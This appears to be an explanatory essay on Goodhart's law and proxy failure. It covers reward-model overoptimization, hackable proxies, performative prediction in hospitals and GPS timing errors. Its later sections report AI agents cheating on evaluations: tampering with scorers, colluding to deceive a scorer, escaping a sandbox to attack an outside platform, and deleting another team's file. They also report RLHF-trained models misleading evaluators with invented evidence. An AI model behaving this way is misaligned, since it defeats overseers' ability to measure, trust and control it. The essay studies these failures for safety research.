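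The developer could have avoided this by fitting a curve instead of a line, if the data had shown the bend clearly enough. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe situations where even a formula that is correct for ordinary cases fails beyond some point, because a different one applies there. For example, an instrument that measures wind speed may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

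This resembles the problem of an unchanged judge applied to new cases, except that here the optimization produces them. Length is a real example. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists wordiness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the common results of optimizing language models against reward models. It traces such behaviour to compressing a complicated goal into a single score. A valid proof and a made-up argument can receive the same score, and the made-up argument may be easier to produce.

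### How the true reward rises and falls

The best-known measurements date from 2022, when language models were much weaker than today's. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how the true reward changes as a model optimizes a proxy. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

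They then optimized the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The alternative was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In both cases, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two curves fitted the gold scores well:

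best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. On the first curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level when d is twice that value and the KL divergence is four times as large. With reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting level only at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

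Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers (10 nats). OpenAI, where they worked, reported that reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats in tasks such as summarization before the true objective began to fall.

Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance as a smaller model's. A KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the training settings.

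If the only error were independent and normal, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mostly to extremal failure. Kwa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion because they found evidence of light tails, which should have prevented a decline if the errors were independent of quality. They suspect that whatever earns an undeserved reward also tends to make an answer worse, as padding does.

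The main weakness of the experiment is that the "true" reward came from another model. Both the gold model and the proxies were built on GPT-3, so they may have shared errors, and an answer that both overrated counted as good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out any further gap between the labels and what people want. The curves show how a proxy's score diverges from the gold model's score, and it may diverge from human judgement earlier.

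*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the finding to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. A model, this time GPT-4, again stood in for the truth.

### How much optimization the data can support

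A proxy trained on more comparisons can withstand more optimization, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified case in which the true values of different answers are independent and normally distributed. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in T can't exceed

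σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of T and p is the chance that a given answer suits a given question.

The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so can't expect them to be better than average. Choosing the best of 2M answers gives a gain of only about √(2 × log 2M) standard deviations. Doubling the gain therefore requires raising M to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The formula also suggests letting the distance K grow in proportion to log M. A smaller distance wastes some of the data, while a larger one adds nothing and risks overoptimization.

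Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score it reached at any amount of optimization. The square root of log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when the labels had no noise, and about 95 to 96 per cent when a third of the labels had been changed at random.

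A formula with log M instead of the square root of log M did almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The data clearly rule out growth proportional to M or its square root, so collecting more comparisons brings sharply diminishing returns. A developer without a gold model couldn't tell where each peak was.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) judged correctness with an answer key instead of a model. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately crude proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. Its average response grew from 107 to 193 words, and the average number of legal terms rose from 0.09 to 1.08. Accuracy fell from 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 7 per cent.

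The share of the model's responses with a proper final answer dropped from 90 to 11 per cent, and about two-thirds of the remaining 35 or so answers were correct. The model may have learned not to commit to an answer, or it may have run out of space, because responses were limited to 256 tokens (word fragments), the final answer came last, and the proxy rewarded length well beyond that limit. Sahoo and Shenk couldn't tell which. Either way, the proxy rose while the target fell, but a result from such a crude proxy is weak evidence of how often carefully trained reward models fail.

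### Whether optimization must end badly

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) make the much stronger claim that without a principled limit on optimization, general-purpose AI is liable to escape human control irreversibly. They argue that some gap between intention and behaviour is unavoidable, because developers can't fully specify what they want and training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies even the specified objective. They consider it plausible that strong optimization will by default make this gap harmful, and say that nobody can tell in advance how much optimization would do so.

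The first step is hard to dispute, but a gap alone isn't enough to cause harm. In the example with normal errors, half of the winning score is error, yet T keeps improving however strict selection becomes. Maier and colleagues reply that selection works this well only under narrow conditions.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot makes a definite yes-or-no choice about cleaning each room.

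This protection disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on one day in ten, earns 0.1 points on the second proxy, while cleaning only the kitchen every day earns none. The owner would much prefer the clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if a system can choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. If the system has only a finite number of options, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

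The definition is very strict, as they acknowledge, because it depends on whether any improvement in the proxy could make things worse, even if training would not. A robot that maximizes the second proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom every day, which is worth 2 of the 3 possible points.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, and gave each one a random true reward and proxies that resembled it to different degrees. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward first rose and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder. This percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't carry over to real AI systems, but the experiment shows that the decline isn't inevitable.

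They explain the decline geometrically. Suppose a system can divide up to 10 units of effort between clarity and accuracy. The true reward is clarity plus twice the accuracy, while the proxy is twice the clarity plus the accuracy. At first the system can improve both, and it raises the proxy fastest by adding two units of clarity for each unit of accuracy. When it reaches the 10-unit limit, at 6.7 units of clarity and 3.3 of accuracy, the true reward is 13.3. The system can now raise the proxy only by moving effort from accuracy to clarity. When all the effort goes into clarity, the proxy has risen from 16.7 to 20, and the true reward has fallen to 10.

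Stopping when the effort runs out would have avoided the loss. Karwowski and colleagues developed an early-stopping method that provably avoids such declines, but a developer needs some idea of how much the true reward might differ from the proxy to know when to stop. Even without stopping early, the system in this example ends up better than it started.

As another safeguard, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan propose replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence in *Correlated Proxies* (2025). The chi-squared divergence takes the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages it over the starting model's outputs. The squaring makes it much more sensitive than the KL divergence to rare outputs that become more common. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, moving from errors above 100 to rarer errors above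 10,000 reduces the KL divergence from 0.08 to 0.002 nats but raises the chi-squared divergence from 100 to 10,000.

A short calculation shows what this measure can guarantee. Express X and T in standard deviations from their averages under the starting model, and let r be their correlation there, which must be positive. X then consists of r × T and a remainder that is uncorrelated with T and has a variance of 1 − r². Optimization can raise the average of this remainder by at most its standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so

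average T ≥ (average X − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)) / r

Selecting the top tenth of answers gives a chi-squared divergence of 9. If the scores are normal and the correlation r is 0.9, the selected answers average 1.75 on X and at least 0.5 on T. This bound holds however heavy the tails of the error are, and even if the error depends on T. Selecting the top hundredth raises the divergence to 99, and the formula then guarantees no gain at r = 0.9, but guarantees a gain of at least 1.27 at r = 0.99. A correlated proxy is therefore safe only up to a certain amount of selection, which depends on the correlation.

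The most pessimistic theorems concern systems with no such limit. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment well enough to bring about whichever achievable outcome scores highest on the proxy. Most possible outcomes are bad, and random behaviour is harmless because it doesn't achieve anything unusual. They proved that such an agent is safe only if the proxy contains a minimum amount of information about the true reward. The minimum is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the proxy must identify before one is likely to be achievable.

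Suppose, in a simple version of Marklund and colleagues' model, that one outcome in a million is safe, each outcome is achievable with a probability of one in a million, and the agent must reach a safe one at least half the time. The proxy then needs at least 9 million bits, or about 1.1 megabytes. If each outcome is achievable with a probability of only one in 10¹⁵, the minimum rises to about 1.1 petabytes. They suggest that a coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes, but this is a rough illustration.

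The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences aren't like that, since someone who wants to avoid one blackout wants to avoid blackouts in general. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value and argue that the minimum information the proxy needs would remain very large. But they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all unachievable, which they call an extreme assumption. If at least one outcome in a broad group such as "no blackouts" is usually achievable, the proxy needs far less information.

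They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However tight the limit on a proxy's information, some proxy within that limit makes the agent more useful than no proxy would, provided that a penalty keeps the agent close enough to its harmless starting behaviour. The only other condition is that some of the equally promising ways to start turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't show how to find the proxy or how strong the penalty should be.

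The mathematics doesn't show that optimization must end badly, but a developer may not know how far to go, since the proxy score alone can't show where T begins to fall. Gao and colleagues could predict the decline because they had a gold model to measure it with. Developers without one can have people label some of the winning outputs at several stages of optimization, and stop when the labels no longer improve. This can reveal errors that ordinary checks miss, because selection concentrates the errors in the winners. In the example of the judge with the rare bug, 100 ordinary answers would probably include no errors, but the winner of almost every batch of 10,000 would have one.

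## When the measured system influences the measure or the reference

Labelling a sample of the winners can show a developer where optimization starts to fail, as long as the winners don't sway the people who label them. The measured system often influences the measure, the reference or the target itself. Students who know how a teacher grades can change what they do in class. If a model flags a patient as high-risk, the patient may get a treatment that lowers the risk.

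### Causal and adversarial failure

In causal Goodhart failure, someone acts on the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the target, although the two were correlated before. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so makes the number of questions part of the grade. Suppose students who ask ten questions a term score 8 points higher in the exam than those who ask none, but only because interested students both ask more and study more. The teacher could use the count to pick better students for an advanced class, but rewarding questions would produce more questions without raising exam scores. Once the quiet students also asked ten, the count would no longer identify the interested ones.

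The same can happen with reward models. Gao and colleagues explain that if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. They expected this to look much like regressional failure in their experiments, so a developer couldn't tell the two apart from the curves alone.

In adversarial failure, someone with other aims exploits the measure, whereas the examples above don't require anyone to want it to fail. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying residents for each dead rat, and later for each tail. Rats without tails soon appeared in the city, perhaps because people had released them to breed, and some residents began to farm rats. When the programme ended, people released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

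### A theory of proxy failure

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) argues that a single mechanism explains this case and many others in economics, biology and machine learning. In its account, a regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government and the agents were the residents. Among peafowl, the females are the regulator, the males are the agents, and a showy tail is a proxy for a fit mate. The paper describes addiction in the same way. Dopamine is the brain's proxy for the value of an action, and a drug raises it directly without providing anything of value.

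According to the theory, pressure to move the proxy away from the goal arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are ways to raise it that are partly independent of the goal. The agents don't need to understand what they are doing, since trial and error or random mutation will also find the easy ways to raise a proxy.

Constraints on the regulator can limit this pressure. A peacock whose tail grows too large dies, and a company that rewards its staff for the wrong things may go bankrupt. John and colleagues therefore expect proxy failure to last longest where these constraints are weak, as in some public institutions.

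The journal published 20 commentaries with the article. One objection was that some of the supposed failures disappear if the goal is named correctly. Nonacs argued that a peahen's real goal is successful offspring, and that her preference for a showy tail serves this goal because sons who inherit the tail will attract mates. Pernu similarly argued that addiction is a success for the dopamine system. John and colleagues replied that there is no single correct goal, and that a proxy fails or succeeds only relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent. This makes the theory consistent but harder to test, because anyone can make a failure appear or disappear by choosing another goal. A fair test would have to fix the goal in advance.

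Bartlett objected to treating evolution's selection of traits like a person's choice of actions. The reply was that the two processes differ but work similarly enough for proxies to fail in both.

Kapeller and colleagues pointed out that proxies can also fail without anyone optimizing them. John and colleagues accepted this and now distinguish open failure, where the proxy was poor for other reasons, from closed failure, where optimization made it worse. Relying more heavily on the proxy may still help in an open failure but tends to do further damage in a closed one.

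Ullman and Bridgers describe a child who, told to put the tablet down, puts it on a table and goes on watching. The child understood the parent's goal, which was neither hidden nor hard to measure. Ullman and Bridgers suggest that reminding the child of this shared understanding ("you know what I mean") can work better than adding more rules, though it wouldn't help with a machine that only optimizes a formula. John and colleagues doubt that such cases belong in their theory, which treats a proxy as a single number so that they can use the mathematics of optimization. The distinction would matter for the model that secretly used a chess engine, because defining the score better and making the request clearer are different remedies.

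The theory is most useful for recognizing the same problem in different fields. It doesn't predict how far a given proxy will diverge. John and colleagues also say that one of its central ideas, that more complex systems are more prone to failure, still needs rigorous testing.

Another commentator, Watve, described how those who could correct a proxy may benefit from its failure. Researchers gain from publishing in journals whose papers attract many citations, and the journals gain from the citations, so both have a reason to inflate citation counts. Universities and funders could read the research instead, but counting citations is less work for them.

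### An observer who leans on the reading

The officials in Hanoi could at least have inspected the sewers to find out whether the number of rats was falling. An independent check of this kind becomes weaker when the person who supplies the reference value has already seen the reading. Suppose an AI judge scores answers from 0 to 100, and a reviewer gives each answer a second score with the judge's score on the screen. Let C be the displayed reading. If the reviewer leans on it, the reference value might be

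R = (1 − k) × T + k × C

where k is 0 for a reviewer who ignores the display and 1 for one who copies it. The visible disagreement is then

C − R = (1 − k) × (C − T)

or only 1 − k times the true error. If an answer deserves 70, the judge displays 80 and k is 0.8, the reviewer gives it 78. An error of 10 looks like an error of 2, and resetting the display to the reviewer's score leaves an error of 8.

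This illustration is not fitted to data. It assumes that the reviewer would get T exactly right without the display and relies on the display equally in every case.

Repeating the correction reduces the error, but more slowly than it seems to. If the reviewer relies just as much on each corrected display, the error falls from 10 to 8, then 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1. At that point the disagreement is only 0.8, so a developer who accepts anything below 1 will stop.

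Steady drift is harder to notice. Suppose the judge starts out correct but drifts up by 1 point a month, and the developer resets it to the reviewer's scores every month. The error gradually rises to 5 points before each reset and 4 points after. The judge and the reviewer then differ by only 1 point before each reset, which is exactly that month's drift, so the monthly correction appears to work perfectly.

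The developer can't determine k from C and R alone. A disagreement of 2 points could mean an error of 2 if the reviewer ignores the displayed score, or an error of 40 if k is 0.95. The developer can estimate k without knowing T by adding 5 points to the displayed score in a random half of the cases. If the reviewer's scores in that half are 4 points higher on average, k is 0.8, and the true error is five times the visible disagreement. It is simpler to hide the displayed score until the reviewer has given a score.

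### Predictions that change outcomes

In medicine, a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. When doctors act on a model's warnings, even an accurate record of deaths doesn't show how many patients would have died if the doctors had not acted.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*, published in 2020. Suppose a hospital's patients have a 40 per cent risk of some complication, and staff take more precautions when the predicted risk is higher, so that

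actual risk = 40 − 0.5 × predicted risk

with both risks in per cent. A model developed before anyone acted on its predictions says 40, and the actual risk falls to 20. The hospital concludes that the model overpredicts and refits it to say 20. Staff then take fewer precautions, and the risk rises to 30. Further refits take the actual risk to 25 and then 27.5, and it eventually settles at about 26.7, where prediction and outcome agree.

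Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if refitting it to the data its use produces does not change it. They proved that repeated refitting leads to such a model if the predictions affect the data weakly enough and the measure of prediction error meets certain mathematical conditions. If staff in the example reacted more than twice as strongly, each refit would overshoot by more than the last.

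The stable model is perfectly calibrated, but more patients have the complication than under the original model, which seemed to be badly wrong. (Whether the hospital should prefer the original also depends on what the extra precautions cost.)

Matthew Lenert and colleagues had warned hospitals about this in 2019, in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success*. A model appears to deteriorate faster when it and the treatments it prompts work better, so refitting it isn't always right. They recommend including the treatments in the model.

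A prediction can also confirm itself by making the outcome worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, published in 2025 by Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, proves that a model can harm patients and still rank them well after deployment. Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with an advanced cancer. Half of the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 40 per cent of them survive six months, compared with 60 per cent of the others. The hospital adopts a model that predicts these rates, then stops giving radiotherapy to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 50 per cent. If radiotherapy had been helping the patients with fast-growing tumours, their survival rate might fall to 20 per cent. The c-statistic would then rise from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates would be further apart.

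A calibration check would initially detect the problem, since the model predicts 40 per cent survival and only 20 per cent of these patients survive. But refitting the model to predict 20 per cent makes it perfectly calibrated, and the hospital will go on withholding a treatment that would double their chances of survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because its use hasn't changed the outcomes. Deploying the refitted model likewise leaves survival at 20 per cent, so the harm caused by the first model continues.

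These results show what can happen, but not how often it does. A hospital could measure a model's effect by randomly choosing which doctors see its predictions and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

### Training on human approval

When developers train an AI model on people's approval, the model can earn more approval by giving better answers or by making its mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues examined which of these happens. They used standard RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long texts and to solve programming problems, both tasks with known correct answers. They then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right.

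After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs. Some wrong answers came with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators thought to run.

The training lowered the evaluators' specificity. If a developer measured specificity before training and used that value in a Rogan–Gladen correction afterwards, the value would be 0.24 too high for the questions. If half of the answers were wrong and the developer's estimate of Youden's J was 0.5, the corrected score would also be 0.24 too high.

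The experiment used models much weaker than today's, and its evaluators worked under time pressure, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems or more careful evaluators. The models could produce this result without intending to mislead, because training reinforces whatever people approve of.

AI judges can make the same kind of mistake. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, had a small language model judge attempts at customer-service tasks, including bookings that sounded successful but had not gone through. With general instructions, the model passed 17.3 per cent of the failed attempts. With instructions developed from attempts with known outcomes, it passed 11.5 per cent. This is a reduction of a third, although Quinn and colleagues call it roughly half, and it could be due to chance because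 it comes from just three attempts.

### How often current AI agents cheat

In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models weren't capable enough for adversarial failure, and warned that their curves might not hold once models became capable enough. Current AI agents do exploit their tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). A model that cheats may appear to have an ability it lacks.

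In the institute's cybersecurity tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of 475 runs each, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). For example, they searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the task. Neither their answers when researchers asked about the cheating nor their written reasoning revealed every case.

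The AI security company Gray Swan launched a more recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others reported in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
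| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 |

Four open-weight models scored between 16.6 and 44.1 per cent. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent meant to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

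The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be due to chance, but the order of the leading models is uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The rates also depend on which 25 scenarios Gray Swan chose, so they don't show how often an agent would cheat in a company's everyday work. They also don't show how much damage the cheating would do, because an average over runs counts trivial and serious shortcuts equally.

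Any such rate covers only detected cheating. NIST checked its reported cases of successful cheating by hand, but warns that its software may have missed others and that its figures aren't an absolute claim about any model's behaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this problem by building detectable opportunities to cheat into its tasks. A program can reliably identify when an agent takes one of these opportunities, but this doesn't help count other ways of cheating.

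Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. But if developers start choosing the version of a model with the lowest measured cheating rate, that rate will tend to understate how often the version cheats, just as a winning score tends to overstate performance.

An agent may also behave differently when it works with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was still empty and they had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated. The figure was 94 per cent among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

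Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat started a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had previously seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

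The sentence about visible tests may have encouraged some agents to treat passing them as the whole task, so the 33 per cent isn't a general rate of cheating. But that sentence can't explain the differences between groups that received the same instructions. A developer who tests agents only one at a time may therefore underestimate how often they will cheat in a team.

### Reward tampering

The rat farmers in Hanoi exploited the bounty as the officials had set it up. If they had altered the officials' records instead, a better proxy than tails would not have helped. Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed the corresponding problem for AI systems in their 2021 paper *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*. A system tampers with its reward when it gets a higher reward by changing the process that determines the reward, instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

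The system can interfere with the rule that calculates the reward or with the information that the rule receives. A dieter interferes with the rule by turning the wheel under the bathroom scale, and with the information by leaning on the washbasin while standing on the scale. If the reward depends on people's feedback, the system can also change the reward by influencing those people.

An anchor set may reveal tampering with the rule, because the old answers will also get different scores. It won't help if the system changes only the scores of its own answers, or only the information about them. The readings for those answers may then contain no information about the target, in which case no correction can recover the target from them.

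In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. According to Faisal, they were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents in the test also broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that they were trying to find the answers. Altering the scorer or the scores would be tampering, but stealing the answers leaves the scoring process intact. Gray Swan's overall rate combines tampering with other cheating, so a low rate means tampering was uncommon in its scenarios, but a high rate doesn't show that a model tampers often.

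## Relying on reference values supplied from outside

If an AI agent can alter its own score, its developers have a reason to take the reference value from a source the agent can't reach. The developers may not control that source either, just as the owner of a bathroom scale doesn't control the shop scale used to check it. If they don't, they can't prevent the reference from changing and may not notice when it does, so they have to decide how far to follow it.

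### How much weight to give a reference

Suppose someone's own estimate of T has an error variance of P, and an outside reference has an error variance of Q. The two errors are independent and average zero. The obvious way to combine them is to put a weight w on the reference:

combined estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × reference

The error variance of the combination is

(1 − w)² × P + w² × Q

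which is smallest when

w = P / (P + Q)

If P and Q are both 4, the best weight is 0.5, and the combined estimate has a variance of 2, half that of either source.

Suppose Q is really 16, but the user still believes it is 4. With a weight of 0.5, the variance is 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 16 = 5, which is worse than the variance of 4 the user would have had by ignoring the reference. The best weight, 4/20 = 0.2, gives 3.2. In general, using a reference is worse than ignoring it when its weight is more than twice the best weight. A positive weight below the best one wastes some information but is still better than ignoring the reference.

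The user can also make the opposite mistake and overrate their own estimate. If P is really 16 and Q is 4, equal weights again give a variance of 5, whereas adopting the reference would have given 4.

The user can't tell which mistake they have made from the disagreements between the two sources. The variance of the disagreements is P + Q, so the user expects 8 and finds 20 in both cases. But the best weight on the reference is 0.2 if the reference is less accurate than assumed, and 0.8 if the user's own estimate is.

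### The kilogram's consensus value

Most laboratories that determine mass from the Planck constant use a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force. A few calculate the total mass of the atoms in a silicon sphere. In 2017, the CCM had eight determinations of the Planck constant, some of which differed by up to four standard uncertainties. It asked laboratories to adopt a consensus value until the results became more consistent, and the first took effect in February 2021.

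Stock and Davidson (2026) explain how the CCM arrived at the third consensus value. Three international comparisons put the mass of a 1 kg standard 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 µg below the value based on the BIPM's working standards, which represent the old prototype. The average is 14.9 µg below. The previous consensus value was 7 µg below, so adopting the average would have lowered it by 7.9 µg. Under the CCM's rules, a task group reviews each change and can limit it to 5 µg. The group applied that limit, so the new value is 12 µg below, with a standard uncertainty of 20 µg. According to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented*, laboratories that had followed the second value had to lower their mass values by 5 µg from 1 March 2026.

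The limit is meant to keep the mass scale stable while the experiments are still developing and the group of participating laboratories varies. Without it, one odd comparison could move every country's mass scale, and the next could move it back. The limit also slows the correction of real shifts. Unless the task group made an exception, correcting a shift of 35 µg, the size of the error the BIPM found in 2014, would take seven rounds at 5 µg each, or about two decades at the current pace of one round every three years.

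In 2026 the adopted value differed from the average by 2.9 µg, which hardly matters beside an uncertainty of 20 µg. It was also closer than the average to the result of the latest comparison, although the change between the first comparison and the latest could be due to chance.

The CCM also takes a simple average of the comparisons. Weighting them by their precision would have given −13.9 µg. The simple average has a calculated uncertainty of only 4.7 µg, but the CCM uses 20 µg, the typical uncertainty of one well-developed experiment. The larger figure seems sensible because many of the same experiments took part each time, and averaging doesn't remove an error that a laboratory repeats. Canada's result was above the group's value in all three comparisons, and Germany's was below it in all three.

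The consensus value is less precise than some laboratories' own values. Canada's stated uncertainty is about 12 µg, so under the weighting rule it would rely mostly on its own experiment. But the rule doesn't account for the fact that a shared reference keeps laboratories consistent with each other, even when it is slightly wrong. Without one, Canada and Germany would have assigned masses 50 µg apart to the same 1 kg standard in the 2021 comparison.

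### The GPS timing error of January 2016

Telephone networks, broadcasters and observatories often set their clocks by GPS. The satellites broadcast GPS time and a correction that receivers use to convert it to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time. *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly* (Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, 2016) describes how 15 satellites, half of the fleet, broadcast a faulty correction on 25 and 26 January 2016. Receivers that applied it got a UTC that was wrong by about 13 microseconds, when GPS usually provides UTC to within a few nanoseconds. Navigation was unaffected because it doesn't use the correction.

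Curry (2016), in *SVN 23*, explains that the ground software took a reference date from the oldest satellite in the fleet. The error started when operators retired that satellite without removing it from the software's list. The software then used the start of GPS time, in January 1980, as the reference date and multiplied a tiny drift rate by 36 years. Using the drift rate that the satellites broadcast, this gives about 14 microseconds, roughly the size of the error.

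*The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* (Yao, Lombardi and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the anomaly caused errors in many thousands of clocks. The anomaly also disrupted the BBC's digital radio, because neighbouring transmitters interfere with each other unless they send the same signal in step. One international telephone operator had nearly 2,500 alarms, and about 40 of its timing units had to run on their own clocks because they had no backup signal. A mobile operator with backup signals and rubidium clocks had no trouble.

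*GPS Time Disruptions on 26-Jan-2016* (Mujunen, Aatrokoski et al., 2016) describes an alarm at the Metsähovi radio observatory in Finland that wrongly identified the atomic clocks as faulty. The observatory used GPS to check these clocks, and its software was set up to treat any large difference as an atomic clock error. Staff found that two atomic clocks had kept time without a jump, while three of four GPS receivers had jumped by 13 microseconds at different times. Observatories on other continents then reported the same. The software had also missed the first jump because it checked only one of the four receivers, and it now checks all four.

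A small weight gives limited protection against an error like this. A clock that gives GPS a weight of 0.2 still moves by 2.6 microseconds, which is above the 1-microsecond threshold of Metsähovi's new alarm. Weighting works well for ordinary noise, but for rare, large errors it is better to limit how far the reference can move the clock or to reject values that fail a check.

Receivers could have rejected this correction because its reference date was in May 2014, and corrections are normally valid for only six days. A significant number of receivers did ignore it. Kovach and colleagues propose that receivers use only corrections with a reference time in the next 72 hours, and choose the latest of these. On that week's data, their rule kept the error within 2 nanoseconds, because at least one satellite with a correct value was always in view from every place on Earth. The rule would not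 catch a wrong correction with a plausible date. GPS operators had no alarm for the error and learned of it from users.

### Why one faulty clock takes four

A network can avoid depending on a single time source by having its clocks correct each other. *Synchronizing Clocks in the Presence of Faults* (Lamport and Melliar-Smith, 1985) presents methods that work even if some clocks are "two-faced", showing different times to different observers.

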